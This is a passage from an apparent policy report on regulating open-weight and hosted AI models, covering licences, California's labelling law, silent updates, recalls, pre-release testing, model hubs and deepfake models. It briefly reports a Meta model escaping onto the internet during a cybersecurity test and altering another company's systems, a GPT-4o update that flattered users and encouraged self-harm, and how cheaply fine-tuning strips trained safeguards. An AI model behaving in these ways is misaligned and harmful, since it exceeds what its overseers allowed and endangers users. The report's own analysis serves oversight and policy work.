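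A contract could also make such a promise easier to check. The customer already holds the risk scores. The contract could let an auditor with a security clearance, such as the Department's inspector general, examine the scores and report only whether the customer had kept to the limits. Anthropic would learn nothing about military operations, and the Department might accept a check by its own inspector general more readily than one by a supplier.

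### California's attempt to make developers revoke licences

In the Defense Department's case, the government opposed limits that a developer wanted to enforce. California instead requires developers to enforce limits that the state wants. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942, a 2024 bill) took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires developers to put a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio that their systems produce, but not in text. The label gives the developer's name, the system and the time of creation.

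California's legislature foresaw that people might remove the labelling feature. According to *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, a developer that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the feature. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. The licensee then had to stop using the system, according to the text reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*.

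A company that licenses its model to a known customer through an API can easily comply with the revocation rule by turning off the customer's access. But a developer that has already released an open-weight model under an irrevocable licence can't take the licence back. As the first section covered, GitHub and its allies raised this objection to SB 1000, the 2026 amending bill. GitHub also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify AI systems and deploy them. It preferred the EU's approach, under which open-source developers can simply tell users about good practice in their documentation.

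Kühn also pointed out that even the GPL, a stricter licence that requires people to share their changes on the same terms, ends automatically when someone breaks it. It also requires anyone who can't obey both the licence and another legal duty to stop distributing the software. He concluded that open-source licences could coexist with the California rule. This answers the claim that the law and the licences contradict each other, but a developer with a right to terminate still wouldn't know who had removed the labels.

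#### What the legislature changed

SB 1000 became law on September 30, 2026, the governor's deadline, and took effect immediately. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), no longer requires revocation.

| | SB 942 (2024) | SB 1000, mid-2026 draft | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When granting the licence | Require the licensee to keep the labels | Require compliance and reserve a right to terminate | Tell the licensee about its legal duties |
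| On learning that a licensee has removed the labels | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, either terminate or send a notice |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system | Stop using or sharing the system | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |
| If the licensee doesn't comply | | | The developer reports it to the state's attorney general |

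Suppose a design studio in Sacramento downloads an open image model, removes the labelling code and describes this on its blog. An employee of the developer reads the post at noon on a Monday. The developer has until noon on Thursday to send the studio a notice. If the notice arrives then, the studio has until noon the following Monday to restore the labels or stop using the model, and to tell the developer which it has done. If the studio doesn't reply, the developer reports it to the attorney general, who can seek a penalty of $5,000 per violation.

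The developer never has to revoke anything, so it can keep a permissive licence. The studio's duty comes from state law. The studio may still have the copyright holder's permission to use the altered model, but that doesn't make the use legal.

This is close to a coherent duty for an open-weight releaser. It begins only when the developer knows that an "identifiable" licensee has altered the system, and the law explicitly doesn't require developers to monitor or investigate their licensees. Even a one-person project can send a notice. The weakest part is checking compliance, because the attorney general can ask to see notices but would struggle to prove that a developer had read a blog post and ignored it.

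The law will also miss many cases. If the studio posts its altered model online and a thousand people download it, the original developer only has to notify the studio, because those people didn't alter anything. The studio may also be responsible as a developer, since SB 1000 also removed the exemption for systems with a million or fewer monthly users. If the person who posted the altered model is anonymous, the original developer has no identifiable licensee and no duty to look for one.

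*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary on an August draft, argues that someone who publishes weights under a permissive licence has no licensees "in the relevant sense", so the revocation clause hardly applies to them. That goes too far, because the studio in Sacramento has a licence and anyone can see its name on the blog. But the commentary also identifies a more serious problem with the labelling requirement. Labels must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, yet anyone with the weights can take out a labelling step in an afternoon. The law requires this only "to the extent it is technically feasible" and doesn't explain what that means for open weights. That phrase could excuse releasers almost entirely or, on a harsh reading, make many of their models unlawful.

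Slater sees recent California debates as evidence that open-source developers can persuade lawmakers to correct rules that don't fit them. He adds that this takes technical and legal expertise, which volunteer projects often lack. GitHub and Mozilla can afford to send lawyers to Sacramento, but someone who fine-tunes models at weekends may not hear of a new law until they receive a notice under it.

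### What an unenforceable policy still does

Many people follow rules that nobody enforces. A hospital that reads "not for medical diagnosis" in a licence may choose another model, because its own lawyers and insurers will ask about the licence even if the developer never does. Chae and colleagues argue that usage policies can build shared standards of conduct in this way where legal remedies are impractical. They also suggest showing people the policy when they download a model, since few will look for it afterwards. Usage policies work on organisations with a reputation to protect, but they do not deter criminals such as ransomware gangs.

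A policy can also matter in court after something has gone wrong. In the earlier example of the dosing assistant, suppose the model's licence had forbidden its use for medical advice without a doctor's review. The patient's family could use the clause as evidence that the software firm built the product despite a warning. The developer would use the clause in its defence. But the clause also shows that the developer had foreseen the danger, and a judge may be unimpressed by that defence if the developer had meanwhile advertised the model to hospitals.

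There are arguments against requiring every releaser to have a policy. Each company decides what to forbid, so one model's policy may allow a legal activity that another's forbids. Vague bans on "harmful" content can deter novelists and researchers of extremism, while people who mean harm ignore them. Klyman, whom Chae and colleagues cite, considers such restrictions defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. People also tend not to read long mandatory documents, though Chae and colleagues think this is less of a problem when the readers are developers rather than ordinary consumers.

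A modest duty would avoid most of these problems. Developers who release highly capable models could be required to state a short list of forbidden uses in the licence, repeat it in the model card, and respond when someone shows them a breach by an identifiable person. An inspector could check all of this from public documents and the developer's correspondence. A duty to prevent breaches would be incoherent, since developers can neither see nor stop them.

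The policy is most effective when another company can enforce it. If a hosting company copies the developer's list into its own terms, it can enforce that list against everyone who uses the model through its service, including by closing the accounts of customers who ignore it. Chae and colleagues also want model hubs to restrict or remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A hub can't see that misuse directly, but a clear policy gives it a standard to apply when somebody complains about, for example, a modified version of the model whose maker advertises it for creating fake nudes.

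## What can be corrected after release, and what must be settled before it?

An API provider can correct its model for every customer at once, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't. Many duties that an API provider can carry out after release therefore make sense for an open-weight developer only before release.

### Changing a hosted model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

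GPT-4o's fault was caused by an update, which can reach every user at once and so can break a model for all of them as well as fix it. A provider should therefore usually choose the mildest correction that works. Tightening a filter or moving one capability into a restricted tier disrupts fewer people than withdrawing the model, as Anthropic's customers found when Claude Fable 5 became unavailable within a day.

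Even after a developer withdraws a model, hosted copies may remain available elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days, until September 10. Such a delay does little harm when a model is merely old, but if the model has a dangerous defect, the developer needs a contract that lets it shut down the cloud company's copy on the same day as its own.

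### Telling deployers what changed

Suppose the software firm with the dosing assistant tests a hosted model on 500 questions about drug doses, and the model answers them all correctly. The provider then adjusts the model to give shorter answers, and it starts leaving out the units. Nobody has told the firm that its test results describe a model it no longer uses.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines silent updates as changes that materially affect how a deployed system behaves but that the provider doesn't disclose. The provider may have changed the model's weights or another part of the system, such as a safety filter, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, or the rules that decide which model answers a request.

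One person scored nine developers that run APIs on disclosure, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a second checked whether the evidence supported each score. The scoring used up to 29 questions per developer, worth at most 37 points, on matters such as version names, records of changes, retirement policies and whether safety tests identify the version tested.

The average was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study, which made some of its practices hard to check.

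| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give versions distinct names or dates | 9 |
| Publish release notes | 8 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in the release notes | 2 |
| List which version each general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Let an outsider confirm that the version in use is the one tested | 0 |

Developers thus publish a lot about safety when they launch a model but much less when they change it. The scores cover only public disclosure, so a company would get no credit for emailing its customers about changes. But regulators and researchers wouldn't receive those emails.

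A deployer can miss even an announced change. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases over 19 months. It recorded them in its release notes, but a firm that didn't read the notes could have tested one model and later run another.

Hosting companies also change the models they serve. Quantization can affect a model's answers, but of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed how much it had quantized each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so customers can check that they are still using the version they tested. Since companies already do both, others would struggle to argue that either is technically impossible.

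Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for a duty to disclose:

- If a change gives the model a new dangerous capability, or shifts its abilities or refusals beyond a set limit, the provider evaluates it again in full.
- If its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit, the provider updates the documentation.
- If the provider changes a component such as a filter or the standing instructions, it discloses this within a fixed time.

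The exact limits are left open. Providers could also learn to keep a model's responses to the test prompts steady while its other responses change, so a regulator would have to vary the prompts.

Customers may ignore notices if a provider sends one for every daily change. The provider could record minor changes in a running log and send a notice only when customers should repeat their tests. Details of a new filter could also help attackers get around it, so the provider could warn that the model will refuse more requests about hacking without explaining how the filter recognises them. In an emergency, the provider should fix the model first and send the notice afterwards.

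This duty makes sense because the provider knows what it has changed and can easily tell its customers. Outsiders can check by asking the model the same questions every week, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Without it, regulators would have to rely largely on the provider's word.

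### Correcting copies that others hold

Suppose Z.ai discovers that GLM-5.3 often writes login pages with a serious security flaw. It can correct its own service overnight. It can publish a new version, put a warning on the model's page and write to the 23 other companies that offer the model. But each of the 40 adapted versions on Hugging Face will keep the flaw until its maker rebuilds it. Unlike a device maker recalling a pump, Z.ai has no list of the people it supplied, and those who downloaded the files in September may never look at the model's page again.

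The scans of Ollama servers suggest that many people don't install corrections, even free ones. Upgrading a model can also be harder than upgrading a program, because a firm that has fine-tuned the old version must fine-tune the new one and test its product again.

A releaser can also publish a safety tool, such as a second model that screens prompts and answers. Anyone who has the weights can leave it off, but Tse and colleagues point out that such tools still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers a starting point for their own safeguards. A clinic, for example, wants its dosing assistant to catch errors and has no reason to disable the tool.

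It makes sense to require releasers to warn people once they learn of a serious defect, since they can post the warning and an inspector can read it. A duty to supply a corrected version should depend more on the releaser's resources, because a company that sells access to its model can afford to retrain it and a volunteer may not be able to. Releasers could state at release how long they will provide corrections, as software companies often do. The duty to warn should last longer, because a warning takes little work and old copies stay in use.

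### What "recall" can mean

The EU's Code of Practice seems to require more. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds its model's systemic risks unacceptable must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, or "withdraw, or recall" it. An API provider can do all of these, but a developer that has released the model's weights can only withdraw it, by closing its own service and deleting the official download, and can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

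The AI Act makes this less absurd by defining the recall of an AI system as any measure that *aims* to have the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. The definition covers systems, not models, but if the AI Office read the Code in the same way, a releaser could comply by publicly asking everyone to stop using the model and helping hosts and deployers to replace it. The request would not stop criminals such as ransomware gangs from using the model, though it might persuade legitimate users such as banks.

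For open weights, the part of Measure 4.2 about keeping a model off the market matters much more than the part about recall. The measure also covers risks that a developer can foresee becoming unacceptable soon. Developers who release open weights should take this seriously, because they can't act on those risks later.

The Code's security duties change on publication too. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them, which makes sense because anyone can download published weights. The Code also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public. One company's release can therefore end other companies' duty to guard their weights, and so lower security at those companies.

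### Testing the model that attackers could make

If a developer can't correct a model after release, regulators can ask more of the developer while it still has the only copy. One such duty is to test modified versions of the model that other people could make. Ordinary safety tests show how a model behaves with its safeguards intact. That is reasonable evidence for a model offered through an API, where the safeguards stay in place, but a model with open weights also needs to be tested with its safeguards removed and with extra training in dangerous subjects.

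Few developers report doing this. In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. The developers of Apertus 1.5, a much less capable model, have since tested versions without refusals.

This duty is unusually easy to check. Once the weights are public, any well-equipped laboratory can repeat the tests and see whether the developer understated the danger. That is too late to stop the release, so an outside auditor should have full access to the most capable models beforehand. The later checks would still discourage developers from giving the auditor an overly favorable account of the model.

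The tests matter because safeguards trained into a model have proved fragile. Developers often report that a new defence withstands further training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers try to break these defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that resists thousands of steps.

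Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data made models less safe. A firm that trains GLM-5.3 on its customer emails could, without noticing, end up with a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests. Developers should warn anyone who modifies their models about this and give them a simple set of tests to run afterwards.

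### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also filter their training data so that the model never learns certain things. If a model has never read about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals would still have to supply that knowledge.

The best results so far come from biology. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model and greatly improved the model's resistance to later tampering, but also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues report that filtering in recent studies didn't harm performance on unrelated tasks, though a biologist might notice gaps in the model's knowledge.

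One attempt to filter training data, for gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if someone gives it a textbook that contains the answers, so filtering helps less against people who already know what to look for.

It is also unclear whether filtering could make a model like GLM-5.3 safe. Attacking a server takes largely the same knowledge as repairing one, and researchers don't yet know whether filtering can remove one ability without the other. A law that required everyone who releases a model to filter out "hacking" could produce models that are bad at security in general, which would also hurt defenders.

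A duty to filter should therefore cover only specific subjects, such as enhancing pathogens, where the evidence is good and few users would lose much. Developers would have to keep records of what they removed, because outsiders can test for gaps in a model's knowledge but can't easily tell what caused them. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to learn why some filtering attempts work and others fail.

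### Three zones and the release of GLM-5.3

Test results don't determine how much danger is acceptable. Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.ai, argue that the limit should be lower for an open-weight model than for one behind an API. They consider four factors together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. They consider a release too dangerous when the first three outweigh the fourth.

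They then sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while it evaluates the weights |
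| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a model turns out to be red after release, the developer has no equivalent way to suspend it. Tse and colleagues leave the response to the wider group of companies and authorities involved with the model.

GLM-5.3 is an example of choosing a release channel to fit the risk. Z.ai widened access in stages and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so it could have stopped the release at any point before then.

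Staging a release is especially useful for a model that finds security flaws, because defenders can use the model to find and fix some flaws before attackers have it. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, which is short for that purpose. A software company might fix a flaw in that time, but many of its customers wouldn't have installed the fix yet.

The design of the release stages also affects what a developer learns. If partners can only ask questions through an API, they can't find out what the model would do after someone retrains it. Before an open release, a developer could let them fine-tune the model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data at this stage, since it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still monitor use.

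More technical halfway measures are less promising. A developer can keep part of a model on its own servers and let users run the rest, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also release an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but existing methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of GLM-5.3's size.

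The framework is a serious attempt by a leading open-weight developer to limit its own releases. But Z.ai helped write the standard and supplied the example, and Tse and colleagues don't say what test result would have led the company to keep the weights private. They recommend a "holistic judgment" over separate tests for each of the four considerations. That is sensible for a company making a hard decision, but outsiders can't check it unless the company has written down its limits in advance. A law based on the zones should require developers to publish those limits before they begin testing.

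#### Compared with what?

Developers often defend a release by pointing out that similar models are already available. If criminals can already download a model that does the same thing, releasing another adds little risk. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable, and Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much testing to require. They would require the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and much less for those well behind.

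Small increases in attackers' abilities add up across releases. Suppose each new open model adds 10% to what an attacker can do, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one. Each increase looks minor, but after seven releases the attacker's abilities have almost doubled. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A regulator is better placed to do this, because a developer that delays a release while its competitors publish gains nothing and may lose customers.

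### People who modify the model

Pre-release duties fall on the original developer, but much of the danger comes from what other people do to the model after release. Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the changes are large enough. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a modification is large enough if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

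The compute threshold protects small developers well, since someone who fine-tunes a model to write poetry will never come near it. But removing safeguards also takes little computing power, so the threshold misses the people who make models most dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall add that it mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the system around a model, such as giving it new tools.

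*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares two ways to close the gap. Governments can directly regulate developers who modify a model, for example by requiring them to register, test the modified model, restore its safeguards or report incidents. Or they can regulate the original developer, who would then have to anticipate what modifiers might do.

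Direct rules on modifiers let a regulator act against the person who created the danger, and make clear to honest modifiers what is expected of them. The main drawback is that there are so many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, all over the world. Small firms might leave the market because of the cost of complying, or ignore the rules because they don't expect to be caught. Modifiers may also know too little about how the original model was built to judge what their changes have done.

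Rules for the original developer cover far fewer companies, most of which have the staff to comply. But if regulators could act only against that developer, it could set up a subsidiary to do the risky fine-tuning and escape the rules. Williams and colleagues suggest making whoever holds economic control responsible. Developers might also respond by forbidding useful modifications or watching their customers more closely than necessary.

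Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of duty for original developers and accept that many are impractical for open models. Sorted by whether they need continuing control over the model, the list looks like this:

| Still possible with open weights | Needs continuing control |
|---|---|
| Testing likely modifications | Monitoring what modifiers do |
| Leaving a safety margin for them | Blocking certain modifications |
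| Stating prohibited changes in the licence | Vetting each modifier |
| Sharing information about the model | |

A developer can perform all four duties in the left-hand column by the day of release, but may have to share more information later.

They conclude that governments should issue voluntary guidance for both groups and require original developers to account for modifications. Governments should also monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate those who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This is a good order, but one narrow duty for modifiers is already justified. Nobody should knowingly publish a version of a highly capable model with its protections against mass-casualty weapons removed. The modifier knows what they have done and can easily refrain, and anyone can test the published file. Researchers could still make such versions and share them privately with other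 laboratories.

The British government has taken a similar approach to another harm. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, made it an offence to deal in AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence depends on what the model is for, so it applies even if the modification used very little computing power. Enforcing such a rule against anonymous uploaders is much harder and depends partly on the hubs discussed in the next section.

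### Should open models face the same duties?

In summer 2026, Trump administration officials suggested they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training on the outputs of American models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run many open models, and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against broad restrictions. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says this campaign is part of the reason the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models.

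The campaign had a good case against a ban, even though Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. Many American start-ups build on Chinese open models because they can adapt them cheaply and run them anywhere. Open weights also let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and independent researchers look for faults that a closed developer might miss or hide.

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but doesn't think this should exempt them from safety duties. He points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange if that decision exempted the new model from tests that the old one had to undergo.

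Developers should test open models before release, despite the usual objection that testing is pointless because people will remove the safeguards. If people are likely to remove them, the developer should test the model without them and decide on that basis whether to publish. Safeguards also matter to the many users who never try to remove them and want the model to work safely. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to the objection, which is that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them through an API or by training another model on their outputs. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since an API provider can close the account of someone who tries it.

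The two sides disagree most about what should happen when a model fails. MacCarthy wants the government to ban the model, and argues that American law can reach the hubs and cloud companies most people would get it from. Opponents expect legitimate companies to obey while criminals download the model abroad. Both predictions are plausible. A ban after release would reduce ordinary use a great deal and determined misuse much less, so it would suit a model that tends to cause accidents better than one that helps terrorists. Only a decision before release is likely to do much to keep a model from helping terrorists.

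Another problem for American law is that Z.ai and many other leading open-weight developers are Chinese. MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of access to the American market for every model, and use that condition as leverage in talks with China. A Chinese company that earns money from American customers might comply, but one that gives its weights away for prestige or to win users at home has less reason to.

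### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Proposals in Congress would make such duties compulsory. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. The outline, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), would require developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Outsiders would check their work, and violations would carry civil penalties. The government would get emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stricter laws.

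*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

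When a company provides its model through an API, the choice between emergency powers and prior approval is mostly about cost and delay. With emergency powers, the government can wait for evidence of danger and then order the company to switch the model off. Prior approval would delay many safe models to catch a few dangerous ones, and officials might be slow or favour some companies over others.

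An emergency order against an open-weight model works only if it comes before the weights are published. If the government had issued one against a model like GLM-5.3 during its two weeks of restricted testing, the developer could have fully complied. After publication, the same order could reach only the developer's own service and perhaps those of American hosts. The case for prior approval is therefore much stronger for publishing the weights of a highly capable model than for offering the same model through an API.

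Approval could be required only for publishing a model's weights. A developer could launch its API under the ordinary rules, then apply to publish the weights after testing modified versions of the model. Tse and colleagues already recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever they change how they release a model. The regulator would need a firm deadline for its decision, or it could keep a model closed by not answering. The rule would also need a capability threshold high enough to exempt models like Apertus, since a university can't employ a compliance department for each release. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking for comments, so they have time to write the distinction between API access and published weights into the bill.

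## What should model hubs and hosting companies have to check or remove?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most people download the model from a model hub or use it through a hosting company. A hub distributes the files and doesn't see how people use them, but a hosting company receives every request to the models it runs, so it can take on many of an API provider's duties, including some that the developer can't.

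### Hosting companies

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that governments should police access to models, not the weights. Writing for the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre, he suggests that firms providing access may be the "least-cost avoiders", those able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost. An API's owner can see how customers open accounts and pay, whether they hide behind proxies, and the patterns in their queries long before a regulator could.

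His example is a developer that runs its own API and fails to notice a competitor copying its model. The same reasoning applies to a company that runs somebody else's model. If a criminal uses GLM-5.3 through a hosting company to attack a hospital, the host has the criminal's account and requests, but Z.ai doesn't. Srikumar and colleagues also recommend that platforms offering models for online use monitor that use directly and enforce their terms.

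For highly capable models, a hosting company could reasonably have to:

- screen requests with automated filters and close the accounts of customers who misuse the model
- vet customers who want dangerous capabilities without the filters
- forward reports of serious harm to the developer
- disclose which version it runs and how much it has compressed it
- stop serving a version once the developer or a regulator shows that it has a serious defect.

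The host can do all of these on its own servers. An inspector can check the filters by opening an account and sending test requests, and can check the rest by reading the host's records.

The host didn't train the model, so it knows less than the developer about the model's weaknesses. It shouldn't have to repeat safety tests that the developer has already published. But before selling a highly capable model that nobody has tested, it should have to commission tests or wait for someone else to do them.

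Competition limits what these duties can achieve, because a customer refused by one host can try another company that offers GLM-5.3 or download the weights. Very strict filters could also lead legitimate security researchers to run the model on their own machines, where nobody can see misuse. Hosts should therefore block a narrow set of dangerous requests and warn one another about accounts they close for serious abuse.

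Some customers rent only the processors and install a model themselves. The company that owns the machines knows who is paying but doesn't handle the prompts, and it would have to break into its customers' systems to read them. A duty to filter prompts would therefore make no sense for it, but it can check who its customers are and respond to reports of attacks from its machines.

A developer can keep some influence over hosts through its licence. Sharma notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The clause is probably meant to earn money, but another developer could use a similar one to make large hosts filter requests and pass on reports of harm.

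### When a hub also runs models

Hugging Face is a hub that also offers Spaces, small applications that let visitors run a model in their browser, often for free. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated how easily people could use Spaces to make fake nude pictures.

The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

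To find out what people ask for, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin seem too confident in calling the 73% a lower bound on the grounds that they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. A week of traffic to a few new Spaces may not be typical, and people may have reworded a request several times after seeing the error message. The researchers also couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people, and their code review would miss any checks that Hugging Face runs separately. The finding about the models is harder to dispute, since a single plain request was enough.

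In August, AI Forensics, the organisation behind the investigation, built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such pictures. It ran this on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could run a similar test before it lists an image-editing Space, and again when the creator changes the code. This duty would make sense because the company provides the servers and can switch the Space off.

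### What a hub would need to know

Hubs can't monitor how people use a downloaded file, but lawmakers could still give them several duties.

| Duty | What the hub would need to know | Can it find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Act on notices | Which file the complaint concerns and what is wrong with it | Yes, if the problem is visible in the file or on its page |
| Scan uploads | Whether the file contains malicious code, and what the model can do | Often for malicious code; for abilities, only by running the model |
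| Require documentation | Whether the uploader has filled in the required fields | Yes, but not whether the answers are true |
| Gate downloads | Who wants the model and why | Only what the person enters, unless somebody checks |
| Trace derivatives | Which model the uploader started from | Yes, if the uploader names it; otherwise unreliably |
| Preserve records | Who uploaded which file, and when | Yes, though the account may be under a false name |
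| Warn past downloaders | Who took the file and how to reach them | Only for people who logged in |

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), by Gorwa and Veale, points out that an AI system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. This is part of why hubs are hard to moderate. A photo site's moderator can look at a photo and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a hub's moderator may have to run a model to learn anything about it, and the same model may produce both holiday portraits and fake nudes.

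### Deepfake models on two hubs

The best figures on harmful uploads come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study. It counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub popular with people who make image models. Those models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that let an existing image model depict something new, in this case a particular person. Someone can make one from as few as 20 photos in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

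The count doesn't show how many people used these models for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". But they had a reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people.

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by hand.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
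|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants made to depict an identifiable person | 197 | 1,884 |
| Share | 3.8% | 18.5% |

About 96% of the models that depicted identifiable people targeted women. The comparison between the hubs is rough because the researchers limited the Civitai sample to LoRAs and used a different popularity threshold for each site.

Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its site but didn't explicitly forbid models of people who hadn't consented. An uploader could therefore advertise such a model with innocent sample pictures and stay within the wording of Civitai's rules.

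Hugging Face's stricter rule may have helped, but the 197 models were still on the site, and none of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent. The company seems to have relied heavily on complaints. When Transformer asked about such models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report it. She didn't answer a further question about whether the company was looking for these models itself.

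Civitai's record on child abuse material suggests that hubs can do more when they try. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised to produce such material and removing roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, though they would have missed any with misleading names.

Hubs could also act against uploaders. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which posted 975 of them. About half the accounts posted a single model each, so the other half posted roughly 96% of the total. Banning repeat offenders would therefore achieve much more than deleting their models one at a time, at least until they opened new accounts.

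### Notices and the EU's nudification ban

The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone report an item as illegal to a company that stores other people's content, such as a model hub. The notice should give the item's exact location and explain why the item is thought to be illegal. If a diligent company could recognise from the notice that the item is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the company has actual knowledge of it and must act quickly or lose its protection from liability. If the company removes the item, it must give the uploader reasons. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload.

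This works well when the problem is visible. If a woman reports a model on a hub with her name in the title and her face in the sample pictures, an employee can confirm the facts in a minute. But if someone complains that a criminal used GLM-5.3 to write ransomware, the hub can't confirm it from the file. Even a true complaint would be a poor reason to remove a model that many people use lawfully.

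The employee may still not know whether the woman's complaint concerns illegal content. Many laws against sexual deepfakes cover making or sharing the pictures but don't clearly cover a file that someone could use to make them. The hub can remove the model under its own rules in the meantime.

A new EU ban may make some of these decisions easier. In June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a ban on nudification apps under the AI Act, and the ban takes effect on December 2. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban covers AI systems designed to create intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. It targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them.

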